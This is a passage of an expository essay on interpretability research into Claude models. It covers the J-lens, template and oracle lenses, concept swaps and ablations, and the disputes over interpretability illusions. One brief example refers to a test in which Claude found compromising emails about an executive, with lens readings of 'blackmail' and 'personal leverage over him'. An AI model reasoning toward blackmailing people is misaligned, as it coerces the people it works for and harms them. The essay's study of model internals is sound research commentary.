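Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give that second possibility some mathematical support. Let y be the average of the last-layer activations from some position onward. The straight-line formula that best predicts y from the activation h at that position has the slope

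B = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(y, h) measures how y and h vary together, and Cov(h) how the numbers in h vary with one another. To calculate B, we only have to observe the model. Yan and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to show that if activations follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then the average Jacobian equals B exactly. The J-lens would then be the best linear forecast of what the model is going to output.

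Without the bell-curve condition, the average slope can differ from the slope of the best-fitting line. Suppose y = h³, where h is a single number. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, both slopes are 3. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the best-fitting line has slope 0.6.

Yan and colleagues measured these errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they grow with distance from the output. They suggest that this explains why the J-lens is noisy in early layers. The theorem also assumes that later output depends on one activation, but in a real model it depends on the activations at many positions.

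Some practical evidence suggests that the forecast and the average Jacobian differ. Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens from the activations that typically precede a given word, and they justify it with the same theorem. In early layers, this lens sometimes shows the answer, as the tuned lens does, where the J-lens shows the intermediate step. If the theorem's conditions held closely, the template lens and the J-lens should behave alike.

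Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens's forecasts of the next word are hard to separate from its readings of intermediate concepts. A small share of position pairs contributes most of the lens's average. Many of these pairs connect a position to its own output, and others involve a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. When the researchers left out each position's effect on its own output, the lens agreed with the next token over fewer layers, but the average number of places where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten also fell, from 18.7 to 15.0. Keeping only the strongest fifth of the pairs raised that number to 22.1.

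### Thinking of one thing while copying another

A copying task makes it easier to rule out a preview of upcoming text, because we know what the model will write next. In the citrus example, Claude was copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and Gurnee and colleagues read the activations at "ook", the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. The reading changed to "edly", the token Claude wrote next, only in the last few layers.

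The next word therefore can't explain "orange", but the prompt's mention of citrus fruits can. The readings from a second instruction are harder to explain as an echo of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. At "ook", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven". Neither number was in the prompt or the sentence. "Nine" may just be a word that goes with 3², but getting from there to "seven" requires subtracting 2.

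These are single examples, and the wider results give more support to the echo reading. Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appeared, but just mentioning it made it appear on most trials. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling Claude to ignore the concept because it was irrelevant to the task still raised it above its level when it wasn't mentioned.

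But in every model tested, the instruction to ignore a concept also kept it at a much lower level than just mentioning it did. Both prompts name the concept, so they should have had the same effect if the J-space only repeated what was in the prompt.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. While Claude read the code, they measured the strength of words such as "python" in the J-lens and the response of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed. Across four such tasks, the instruction typically raised the J-lens words by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Real examples, such as actual Python code, moved the probe by three to six.

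The part of the activation that the J-lens leaves out therefore followed the text, while the J-space followed the instruction. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list, although it should have ranked high if the J-space only echoed the text.

### The same text with a different question

The grammatical experiments hold the text fixed and change only the question that comes before it. In one, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens while it read the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They saw the same pattern with other features, including verb tense,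 dialect and tone.

Claude must have used the grammar in both cases, because its next words fitted. But the label appeared in only one, and an echo of the passage can't explain that difference, since the passage was identical. The label could instead be a preview of Claude's output, because Claude was about to write "adjective" only in the case where the label appeared.

A variant with numbers avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the first letter of the number of characters in a line. For a line of 46 characters, the answer is "F", for "forty-six", so Claude never writes the number. Number words still appeared at more positions than when Claude had to state the number. If the J-space only prepared words for output, we would expect them at fewer positions.

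### A sum in three steps

The clearest sequence of readings comes from Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Claude answered "49" without writing any steps. The calculation requires 21, then 42, then 49, and 21 and 42 appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tracked the ranks of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 in the J-lens at the final position. All three were missing from roughly the first third of the layers, then began to climb together. The number 21 was the first to reach the top rank, around 71% of the way through the layers. The number 42 reached it about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

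Someone who favours the preview reading could reply that Claude would write these same numbers if a user asked it to explain its working. The accompanying intervention addresses this objection. For the first step, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum came to some other number, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it came to 21. They added the difference to Claude's activation at a single layer and checked whether the answer changed to match. If the first sum were 30, for example, the answer should be 67.

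This edit changed the answer when made around 71% of the way up, but had no effect much earlier or later. The same kind of edit to 42 worked at around 79%, and an edit to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Late edits presumably fail because the next step has already happened. These edits didn't use J-lens vectors, so if the readings had nothing to do with the calculation, it would be quite a coincidence for the depths to match.

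The readings still leave out much of what happens. Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sum through Sonnet 4.5 and found that "21" appeared already worked out, with no visible contribution from the 4. They conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. A reading of "doubled" contributed to 42, so the model seems to have merged "times" and "2" into one operation. But most of the influence on the answer came through parts of the activations that had no J-lens name.

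### Is the lens circular?

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so its readings agree with what Claude says partly because of how the method works. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the method doesn't guarantee that the same directions will contain the unstated steps of a calculation.

That reply is correct, but it supports the evidence from interventions more than the evidence from readings. Suppose a model kept two copies of "spider", and used one only to name the animal and the other only to look up its number of legs. The J-lens would detect the naming copy and show "spider" in the middle layers, before the "8", as it does in Claude, and the model's reports would match that reading. But swapping the naming copy for "ant" would leave the answer at "8".

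The readings do pass a weaker test. The tuned lens's training ties it even more closely to the model's output than the J-lens is, yet it found the fewest intermediate concepts. A connection to output words is therefore not enough to explain the J-lens's success. The most natural explanation is that Claude keeps intermediate concepts in a form close to the one it uses for saying them.

But finding a concept doesn't show that the model needed it. One of the six sets of prompts consists of short passages that evoke something without naming it. *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, 2026) uses a similar set. In one passage, a woman can't buy groceries without strangers whispering and holding up their phones, and the concept to look for is "fame". The passage contains no question about her. If the J-lens can find "fame" there, it could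 also find "spider" after "spins webs" in a model that worked out the number of legs some other way.

### Concepts without a one-word name

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can show only words or word pieces that have their own token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism", which the software may split into several tokens. In a test where Claude discovered compromising emails about an executive, the lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess that this was the start of "blackmail". A word may therefore be missing from the readout simply because the vocabulary has no token for it.

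The template lens is one way to avoid this problem. For each of about 12,700 common words, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without containing it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages and subtracted the average for all the other words, correcting for directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the word. This lens read "blackmail" as a whole word, and it worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. On many texts, it also ranked a few irrelevant words near the top, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

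To read longer phrases from activations, Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to propose phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction. They rewarded the first model when a combination of the directions came close to the original activation. In the same email test, this "oracle lens" produced "personal leverage over him" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations after a rescaling, leaving most of it undescribed.

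Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) present a method that needs much less preparation in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their Concept Lens takes a first token, such as "black", from an existing lens and has the model complete it using the prompt. It then puts each candidate phrase, such as "black hole", in a fixed, unrelated text to get a direction for it, and checks how well that direction matches the activation. They tested it in five open models on 2,400 sentences that each required an unstated concept of several tokens. Starting from the J-lens, the Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of the sentences on average. The template lens scored lower, at 21.7%, largely because its word list covered only about a quarter of the concepts.

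A model that sees the prompt when it proposes candidates can easily repeat what the prompt says. The second stage partly guards against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the activation, the ranking moved towards the new activation's concept. They also point out that nobody knows whether a model represents the concept a sentence seems to require. If the lens doesn't find "black hole", the lens may have failed, or the model may have answered without representing that concept.

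### Silent layers and unexplained words

Blank and colleagues show that the noise in the J-lens's early-layer readings comes at least partly from the lens itself, so the noise alone doesn't show that the model first processes the text and only later forms concepts it can put into words. Their R-lens calculates the slopes differently, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens showed "Italy" around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked "Italy" below a thousand other words.

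These early words do not show early reasoning, because "Japan" goes with "sushi" in any text, and the echo reading predicts that "Japan" would appear at the word "sushi". The R-lens also had no advantage in the smallest models tested. In most of the larger ones, however, removing its directions for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy on 30 two-hop questions much more than removing the J-lens directions did, so some of what the J-lens misses probably affects the model's answers.

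Even in the middle layers, the J-lens's top words at some positions make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how common this is, or whether such words are noise or something that people fail to recognise. A list of words also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could represent the thought that spiders have eight legs, or just three loosely related words. Nanda considers the J-lens useful but limited, and good for generating hypotheses about why a model behaves strangely.

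A reading can also suggest a story that goes well beyond the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence about the painting. "Bridge" appeared in the J-lens anyway, and so did "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared on 82% of the trials with such a prohibition and on none of the trials where they asked Claude to think of the concept. This doesn't establish that Claude noticed its failure and was annoyed, because the prohibition itself might have produced the word, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The reading also doesn't show whether any later layer used the word.

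## Swapping one silent concept for another

To find out whether later layers use a word that appears in the J-lens, researchers have to change that word and check whether the answer changes. Researchers were already finding and editing unstated steps before the J-lens existed. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The natural way to answer is to go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin, but Texas does not appear in the question. Using a trained approximation that splits the model's computation into more interpretable units, they found separate groups of units for the different steps.

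Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found matching groups in another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using only its ordinary neurons. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer and used those estimates to narrow the set to 257. They then selected by hand 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions fitted the task. For example, two responded to Texas and four promoted naming a capital.

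They then multiplied the activity of each group by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the capital-naming group usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, as if it had completed only the first step.

This is decent evidence for a two-step route, and it doesn't depend on any lens. But Arora and colleagues chose the neurons because their descriptions fitted, and they chose the multiplier separately for each group. One of the six groups had no effect on the top answer. Suppressing "Texas" also doesn't let researchers predict which capital will replace Austin. In a stricter test, researchers insert a particular concept and predict the answer that should follow.

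### Inserting a chosen concept

The swap makes this kind of prediction possible. Suppose again that "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that the activation is (5, 0.8, 3). This is 4.4 parts "spider", 1 part "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 3). Exchanging the strengths gives

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (3.64, 3.52, 3)

The size of this edit depends on the difference between the two strengths. Here it moved 3.4 units from "spider" to "ant". If "spider" had started at 1.2, the swap would have moved only 0.2 units, which might not have changed the model's output. In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues therefore double the edit. Here, doubling would leave "spider" at −2.4 and "ant" at 7.8, giving the vector (2.28, 6.24, 3). Ordinary text may never produce a negative amount of "spider", so a swap that works only when doubled is weaker evidence about how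 the model normally works.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents four worked cases, including the spider sentence and a test of planning. In the planning test, Claude received the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" was already in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", Claude ended the line with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence of planning than the change in the rhyme, because Claude has to choose that word to suit a rhyme it hasn't written yet.

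In the third case, someone asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-lens, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is the weakest of the four cases. In the commentary from Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda points out that the directions for an English word and its translation are probably similar, so editing one may be close to editing the other. The inserted concept is also the answer in another language, so there is little reasoning for the edit to redirect.

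In the fourth case, Claude had to choose between A and B by repeating its last choice or switching. It originally answered "A" to the "happy" prompt and "B" to the "sad" one. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strategies between the two prompts, both answers flipped. "Repeat" leads to A only because the last choice in the prompt was A, so the model has to combine the inserted strategy with that earlier choice. Nanda writes that he has no good alternative explanation for this result.

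Gurnee and colleagues then ran the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the new concept. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that only disrupted the model would often produce a wrong answer, but rarely the one the new concept implies.

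If the swap works as it appears to, these results are hard to reconcile with the echo, by-product and written-words readings, which all predict that the answer will stay the same.

### One swap, many questions

If the J-space holds a concept in a form that many processes can use, the same swap should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to replace "France" with "China" in Claude's J-space for prompts about the capital, the main language and the continent. Claude gave China's capital, language and continent.

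The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions and four concepts in each. Each concept could be swapped for three others, so there were 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. The answer that fit the new concept came first in 76 of them, or 40%. When the swaps were made at double strength, it came first in 101, or 53%.

These rates are lower than for the two-hop questions, possibly because these prompts name the concept. When the prompt contains the word "France", the model may be able to use other traces of that word, whereas an unstated concept exists only where the model has computed it.

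### Reports and implanted thoughts

Swaps also change what Claude reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer", and a swap changed the answer to "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, choosing replacements that weren't among Claude's ten most likely answers, and the swaps reliably moved the replacement towards the top of Claude's ranked answers. This result was to be expected, given how the J-lens selects its directions.

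A second experiment separates holding a concept from being about to say it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of Claude's reply, claiming to have found something. Without any implant, the most likely next word was "elephant", which also ranked near the top of the J-lens output while Claude was still reading the prompt.

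The researchers then added the direction for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. Claude reported lightning at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, and the word didn't become likely any earlier. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the implanted one in most trials.

So a J-lens direction can stay available until the text makes it relevant, and doesn't simply push the model to say a word as soon as possible. This is compatible with a version of the preview reading in which the J-space stores material for later sentences. The experiment can't show that Claude notices implants, because the reply began by asserting that there was one.

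### Splitting a representation in two

Any direction that carries "China" might affect the answer as much as the concept's J-lens direction does. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts by other means and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

For the two-hop questions, the researchers collected prompts that hint at the same intermediate concept in different ways and ask different things about it. For each concept, such as China, they averaged the activations over its prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts to get a probe direction. They then found the combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors that best matched the probe. It accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

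For the report experiment, they started from the activations just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about" a concept. The J-space part of these activations was even smaller, at 6 to 7% of the variance. They rescaled all the edits to the same size so that the larger part would have no advantage. The table shows how often each kind of swap worked. The criterion was looser for reports, where the replacement only had to reach the top five answers.

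| What the swap exchanged | Report: replacement in the top five | Two-hop: fitting answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the other representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part clamped | 0% | 6% |

The small J-space part produced most of the effect in both experiments. In the two-hop experiment, which used 90 prompts, it worked as well as the J-lens vectors.

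Swapping the remainder still changed 28% of the two-hop answers, either directly or because later layers wrote the new concept back into the J-space. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap (from China to France, for example) while holding the J-space part fixed. The success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depended on a later change to the J-space.

However, the clamp does slightly more than block a route, because it also keeps the original "China" in place, where it can compete with whatever the remainder contributes. The 6% is therefore best read as showing that when the J-space part indicated one country and the much larger remainder indicated another, the remainder almost never determined the answer.

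This is close to the clamp test for the spider sentence, in which the animal changes but the J-space part stays at "spider". If the causal claim is right, the answer should mostly follow the clamped part, and it did. If the J-space part were an unused by-product, clamping it would have left the success rate at 28%.

### Does the new concept bring its answer along?

Swaps could also succeed because the inserted direction already contains the answer, as they would if "ant" included a little "6".

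In a more interesting version of this idea, Nanda supposes that a model has a general direction for Frenchness, and that "France" is roughly Frenchness plus "country", while "Paris" is roughly Frenchness plus "capital city". When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could derive Frenchness from "champagne" and "capital city" from "capital" in parallel, then add them to get "Paris". It would not need to identify the country first and then look up its capital. Swapping "France" for "China" would replace Frenchness with Chineseness, and the same addition would give "Beijing".

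If either version is right, the swap works because the concept's direction overlaps with the answer's, so swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth in the model. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by applying each kind of swap at different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against the Frenchness idea, although in an open Qwen model he found some prompts for which the two swaps worked about equally well.

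The timing is less decisive than it looks, because a swap changes the activations a lot when the original concept is strong and very little when both concepts are weak. Before the model has worked out the answer, "8" and "6" may both be weak, so exchanging them does almost nothing. "Spider" may already be strong at that depth, so swapping it for "ant" makes a large change. If the "ant" direction contained some "6", this large change could add enough "6" to alter the answer, and would do so earlier than the direct swap of "8" for "6". The comparison also covers only successful trials, and a median of 17% is compatible with the swap working by addition for some facts.

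Arithmetic provides a better test, because researchers can insert the same number at two different steps. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A direction for "63" that also encoded "70" could explain the first result but not the second. The simplest explanation is that later layers applied the remaining operations to the inserted number.

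The researchers could also change the operation. "Doubled" appeared in the J-space during the multiplication, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. These results, together with the choice between A and B, make answer leakage unlikely as a general explanation, though they don't rule it out for every fact about a country and its capital.

### A route that only the edit opens

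An edit can succeed for the wrong reason even if it contains no information about the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this using a network with three hidden units. The network copies its input to the first and third units, while the second is always 0. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it always equals the input.

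The first unit is disconnected, so changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but no input changes it. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher takes the direction halfway between the first two units and copies the activation's component along it from the second run into the first. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the copy splits this difference equally between the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

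The edit copied the difference from a unit that does nothing into a unit that is normally silent, and it left the third unit unchanged. Anyone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone, so the right last word is "Mary". They trained a direction inside one layer's processing component, though earlier research had found that this component contributes little to the task. Copying the component's activation along that direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Copying the component's whole activation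 didn't reduce the preference at all, which is good reason to be suspicious of the effect from copying only part of it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They developed the training method and regard these cases as ordinary facts about representations that spread over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in some directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. The GPT-2 edit also changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the shift in the model's preference, because several components often perform the same task and changing just one would not flip the answer.

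Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the three-unit network. Removing the disconnected part from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shorter direction produces an output of only 1.8, not 5, so the test appears to reject the one unit that determines the output. But the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and stretching the shortened direction to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also passes the test when stretched this way, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. A network this small therefore can't settle whether the test is reliable.

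The dispute matters here because a J-lens swap also edits only a few directions. The swaps are safer than the GPT-2 edit in some respects. Gurnee and colleagues didn't train their directions to make swaps succeed, and they edit the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue that the problem is less likely. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of a trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect.

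The J-lens also can't pick up a disconnected direction, because it uses slopes, and a direction that never affects the output has a slope of zero. But it can pick up a dormant one. In the three-unit network, the slopes of the output are (0, 2, 1), so a J-lens direction would ignore the first unit and give the dormant unit twice the weight of the working one. Copying the component along that direction from the run with input 5 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output rises by 4, and 3.2 of that comes through the dormant unit. So even if a direction is chosen for its effect on the output, an edit along it can work through a route that is inactive without the edit.

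Two of the other experiments give better evidence about how the model ordinarily works. In the arithmetic experiment with Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues added the difference between two averages of real activations. The equivalent edit in the three-unit network adds (4, 0, 4), which leaves the dormant unit at 0 because that unit doesn't vary between real inputs. The edits changed Claude's answers when made at the depths where the J-lens showed the intermediate results, so the model seems to use those results in its ordinary operation, at least for that sum.

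The clamp result is also evidence that the J-space is normally active in two-hop questions. Holding the J-space at its usual values reduced the success rate of edits to the remainder from 28% to 6%. The clamp blocked changes that the model's own layers would have written into the J-space after the edit.

Neither experiment tests the 50 two-hop swaps directly. Researchers could do so by checking whether the swapped strengths stay within the range that real prompts produce, or by copying the strengths from a real prompt about the other concept. On current evidence, a dormant route is unlikely to explain the results as a whole, but it could explain some individual successes, especially at double strength.

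### The swaps that fail

On 30% of the two-hop questions, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't give the answer that fitted the swapped-in concept. In the tests that applied the same swap to many questions, such failures tended to depend on the kind of concept. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months and between animals worked in 34 of 96 cases, mostly for months. When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the original answer, though the fitting answer often ranked higher than it had before the swap.

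Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. For the number words, they suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside it along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. A third explanation follows from the swap formula, since exchanging two weak concepts makes only a small change. Doubling the edit produced 25 more successes, so some of the original swaps probably failed because the edits were too weak.

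In the sum, swapping the results Claude had worked out, 21 and 42, changed its answer. Swapping the 4 or the 17, which it could read in the prompt, had essentially no effect, and swapping the 7 had only a partial effect. The number words in the other test were also in the prompt. Perhaps Claude takes stated numbers more or less directly from the text and relies on the J-space for numbers it has to compute, but this is a guess from a few cases.

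Swaps involving concepts that need several tokens fail for a simpler reason. When someone asks for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answers "Russian". The J-lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", and editing the vector for its first token, "tch", doesn't change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used the template lens, which has directions for whole words, to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, and Claude answered "German". Across 112 such swaps, the J-lens did much worse on longer names, while the template lens did about equally well on names of any length.

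That can't explain the failures on the 50 two-hop questions, because every intermediate concept in that set is a single token. Imprecise directions may not explain many of them either. On the 90 questions in the split test, the J-space part of an independently built representation succeeded about as often as the J-lens vectors (61% against 60%). If the J-lens vectors were poor approximations to the directions Claude uses, the J-space part, which combines up to 25 of them, should have done noticeably better.

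Some of the remaining failures may come from second copies of the concept, as in the "u or v" network, where changing one unit has no effect while the other still works. In others, Claude may never have taken the intermediate step. The question's subject and its answer may have appeared together so often in training that Claude links them directly, in which case replacing the intermediate concept would change nothing. A failed swap looks the same in both cases, so Claude may still have recalled a memorized answer to these questions.

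## Tasks that fail without the workspace and tasks that do not

A failed swap is easier to interpret when the same swap changes Claude's answer to a different question about the same text. Gurnee and colleagues use this approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to test whether routine processing works without the J-space.

### One passage, four tasks

The researchers gave Claude short prose passages without naming the language and set four tasks on each: name the language, answer a question that depended on knowing it, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched languages partway through. At the tokens of the question, they then swapped the J-lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

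| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | "Yes" | "Yes" |

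Across eight passages, the swap changed Claude's answers on essentially every trial when Claude had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. The language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so someone who only read the activations would have seen no difference between them.

This is why a single experiment can show that a model uses a representation for one task but not for another. When Claude had to name an author, its later layers took the language from the J-space, so replacing "Spanish" with "French" there changed the answer. When Claude continued the passage, those layers must have got the language from somewhere else. The Hugging Face article describes two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only the one used for report and flexible reasoning.

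"Unused" may be slightly too strong, though. Every word of a Spanish passage is evidence that the next word should be Spanish. As in the "u or v" network, the J-space might contribute to the choice of language even though other routes are enough to determine it. Researchers could check this with a passage made up mostly of names and numbers, which could continue in either language. If the swap made Claude continue in French there, "Spanish" would be contributing to continuation.

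Gurnee and colleagues point out that Claude still noticed the French sentence after the swap had relabelled the surrounding language as French. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude could have used labels in the J-space and still answered "Yes". A swap exchanges the strengths of two labels, so if it also reached the French sentence, it relabelled that sentence as Spanish and the labels still disagreed. If the swap reached only the question, Claude could have compared the unedited labels in the passage.

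### A count that appears on request

The J-space contained information about the language whether or not the task needed it there. For line length, the J-lens showed essentially no number words while Claude was just continuing a text, but when Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a 46-character line, number words appeared at twenty positions in the same passage.

The researchers then applied a swap at every position that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. Claude's answer changed from "46" to "65", one less than the mapping implies. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the answer changed from "F" to "S". But when Claude was continuing the text, the swap did not move the line breaks. The same pattern held across eleven passages.

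The swap changed neither the line breaks nor the Spanish continuation, but the line-break result is weaker evidence. "Spanish" was clearly present in the workspace during continuation, so the researchers had something to replace, whereas the numbers were not clearly present during line breaking. Swapping them therefore changed almost nothing in the workspace, and the line breaks would have stayed the same even if the model used whatever traces of the numbers were there.

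The evidence that line breaking bypasses the J-space therefore comes mainly from the J-lens readings. Claude broke its lines at about the right column, so it had the count in some form, but the J-lens didn't show it. The J-lens might miss the format Claude uses for a running count. Still, when Claude was asked for the number, the count appeared in the readings in a form that Claude used for its answer.

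### Deleting the strongest directions

Swaps test one concept at a time, and researchers have to know which concept to look for. To test the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten J-lens directions most strongly present at each token position, across a range of layers, and deleted the activation's component along each. They used three strengths, light, medium and heavy, which differed in the range of layers they covered.

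The one exception was that they did not delete a word's direction if the word was among the ten most likely next tokens in the unedited run. Deleting the direction for "8" just before Claude answers "8" might stop it from saying the number, but we would learn nothing about how it had worked out the answer.

Claude answered almost all of the two-hop questions correctly without the ablation, but its accuracy fell to near zero under heavy ablation. The ablation affected Claude's next-token predictions much less on ordinary text. The predictions that did change had often depended on something Claude had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the ablation, Claude wrote something fluent and plausible but more generic.

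As a control, the researchers also deleted random directions. This comparison is fair only if both edits change the activation by about the same amount, and deleting random directions usually changes it very little. In an activation with 5,000 numbers, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/5,000 of the squared length, so ten of them account for about 0.2%. The ten strongest J-lens directions would usually account for much more. A model could still perform a task after random directions were deleted because the deletion removed so little.

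Gurnee and colleagues also ran better controls. On two-hop questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output probabilities roughly twice as much as deleting the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word. In a separate test of how Claude describes experience, they compared the J-space ablation with control edits of the same size, and only the ablation made Claude's language much more detached. The tasks the model can still do after the ablation are also a partial control, because they show that the edit doesn't break the model altogether.

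### Which of the fourteen tasks survived

Gurnee and colleagues ran the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 across fourteen tasks and used an unedited copy of the smaller Haiku 4.5 for comparison. Twelve of the tasks fell into two groups.

| Sonnet 4.5 with the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near its normal score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); picking the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD); judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
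| Well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions; trivia questions without options (TriviaQA); completing analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet; translation; summarising; writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, one with written steps and one without. Writing out the steps made Claude's performance much more robust.

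The ablation didn't weaken Sonnet in general. If it had made Sonnet worse than Haiku at everything, Sonnet should have done worse on the exam questions too. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, Claude can still parse, classify and extract text, but can't build an abstract picture of the context and generate new content from it.

But the groups also differ in what Claude has to write. In the tasks it could still do after the ablation, Claude mostly chose from a few options or copied words from the prompt, whereas it had to produce the answer itself in the tasks it failed. Exam and trivia questions both require factual knowledge, and the most obvious difference is that exam questions come with options. The ablation may therefore have damaged Claude's ability to produce a word that wasn't in the prompt, whether or not the task required several steps.

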